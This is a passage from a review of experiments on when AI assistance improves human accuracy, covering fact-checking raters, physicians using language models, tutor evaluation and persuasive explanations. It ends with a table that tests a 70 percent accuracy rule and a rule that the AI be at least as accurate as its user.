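Only the search results with selected quotes significantly improved overall accuracy. Showing quotes, reasoning and a verdict together raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. If those effects stayed the same, raters with this display would break even when the AI was right on about 53 percent of such sentences. The quotes alone did not lower accuracy even when the AI's verdict was wrong, so on these figures they have no break-even point.

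This depends partly on what counts as the aid's advice. Quotes can be useful even if the AI reached the wrong verdict from them, and raters who saw only the quotes never learned its verdict. The verdicts' accuracy of 60.5 percent is therefore a poor measure of how reliable the help these raters received was.

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, who had become better at fact-checking and now got 74.1 percent of the difficult sentences right when working alone. The quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. The AI and the sentences were the same, but help that had been roughly neutral for less practised raters was now harmful, as would be expected if the break-even point rises with the user's skill.

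The AI was more useful when it handled the easier cases itself. Accuracy was 91.3 percent when its verdict was used for the sentences where it was confident and the majority vote of raters with quotes was used for the rest. The AI alone reached 87.7 percent.

### Language models and professional users

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8 percent of the time alone and 82.6 percent of the time with a language model's help. They switched to the model's answer 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 35.4 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

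Both rates are nearly twice the averages that Berger and colleagues found, but their ratio is almost the same, 0.55 compared with 0.59. By the advice-taking formula, these physicians would break even with a model that was right about 57 percent of the time. The confidence interval for the rate at which they resisted wrong advice is consistent with break-even points from about 45 to 65 percent.

Other professionals have made less use of good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 95 people evaluated tutors' responses with help from versions of GPT-4 that were up to 88 percent accurate. People using the AI did better than people working alone but worse than the AI by itself. Experienced tutors often overrode its correct suggestions, while people without tutoring experience followed it more consistently and gained more. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI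 that outperformed most of them were no more accurate on average with it than without it.

Fluent explanations don't reliably help people decide when to follow a language model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict incomes or whether students would pass a class, with GPT-4o's predictions to help them. Some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the predictions, but none of the three styles meaningfully changed people's accuracy. With explanations, people followed more of the wrong predictions as well as more of the correct ones.

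Explanations can help more when the user can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support for visual puzzles and for logic problems from the US law school admission test. On the logic problems, explanations written by a language model led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of explanations written by experts. A reader can test each step of a logical argument against the problem, but has little to test in a plausible explanation of why a student will fail a class.

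Most of these experiments used one model or several of similar accuracy. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the AI's accuracy varied between participants because each saw a different sample of cases, but no one worked without the AI. No experiment seems to have compared professionals' performance alone with their performance using language models of several accuracies, so there is no direct estimate of how accurate a language model must be to help them.

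### Two simple rules

The next table lists results for which the accuracy of the user, the AI and the two together is known or can be estimated, including three from earlier experiments on hotel reviews, birds and faces. The results can be used to check two rules for when an AI helps. One is that the AI must be right more than 70 percent of the time, and the other is that it must be at least as accurate as its user.

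| Study | Task and aid | User alone | AI alone | User with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrera and colleagues | Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Helped |
| Cabrera and colleagues | Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Helped |
| Carragher and colleagues | Matching faces | 76% | 98% | 85% | Helped |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Income | About 64% | 84% | About 72% | Helped |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Reoffending | 64% | 69% | About 61% | No clear change |
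| Li and Steyvers | Dots, useless confidence ratings | 57% | 66% | 67% | Helped |
| Li and Steyvers | Dots, excellent ratings | 53% | 66% | 78% | Helped |
| Li and Steyvers | Dots, weaker AI, excellent ratings | 57% | 55% | 78% | Helped |
| Jain and colleagues | Facts, selected quotes | 67% | 61% | 73% | Helped |
| Jain and colleagues | Facts, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 67% | 61% | 70% | No clear change |
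| Jain and colleagues | Facts, practised raters, full display | 74% | 61% | 70% | Harmed |

All four AIs with accuracy above 70 percent helped their users. Of the seven results below that level, four showed a benefit, two showed no clear change and one showed harm. The other rule, which compares the AI's accuracy with its user's, predicts these results about as well. The AI helped in five of the six cases where it was more accurate than its user and in three of the five where it was less accurate, in line with the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people often gain from an AI weaker than themselves. In this small set, AIs usually helped when they satisfied either rule and often helped even when they failed one.

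The count is weak evidence because several rows come from the same experiment and the selection is not systematic. The dot task's percentages are also not comparable with the others because it had four possible answers. Accuracy of 55 percent with four options requires a d' of about 1, which corresponds to 69 percent on an unbiased yes-or-no task. Accuracy of 66 percent with four options corresponds to about 75 percent. On that scale, the two stronger dot AIs were above the 70 percent threshold and the weaker one was almost exactly at it. The success of the quotes is not a clear exception to either rule because the table gives the accuracy of a verdict that raters did not see.

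These corrections remove most of the apparent exceptions to the 70 percent rule, but two AIs close to the threshold still had sharply different effects. The AI that predicted reoffending was right 69 percent of the time and produced no measurable gain. The weaker dot AI, whose accuracy was equivalent to about 69 percent, raised its users' accuracy by 21 percentage points. It was also slightly less accurate than its users, so it is an exception to the matching rule on any scale. The bird result is another exception to that rule.
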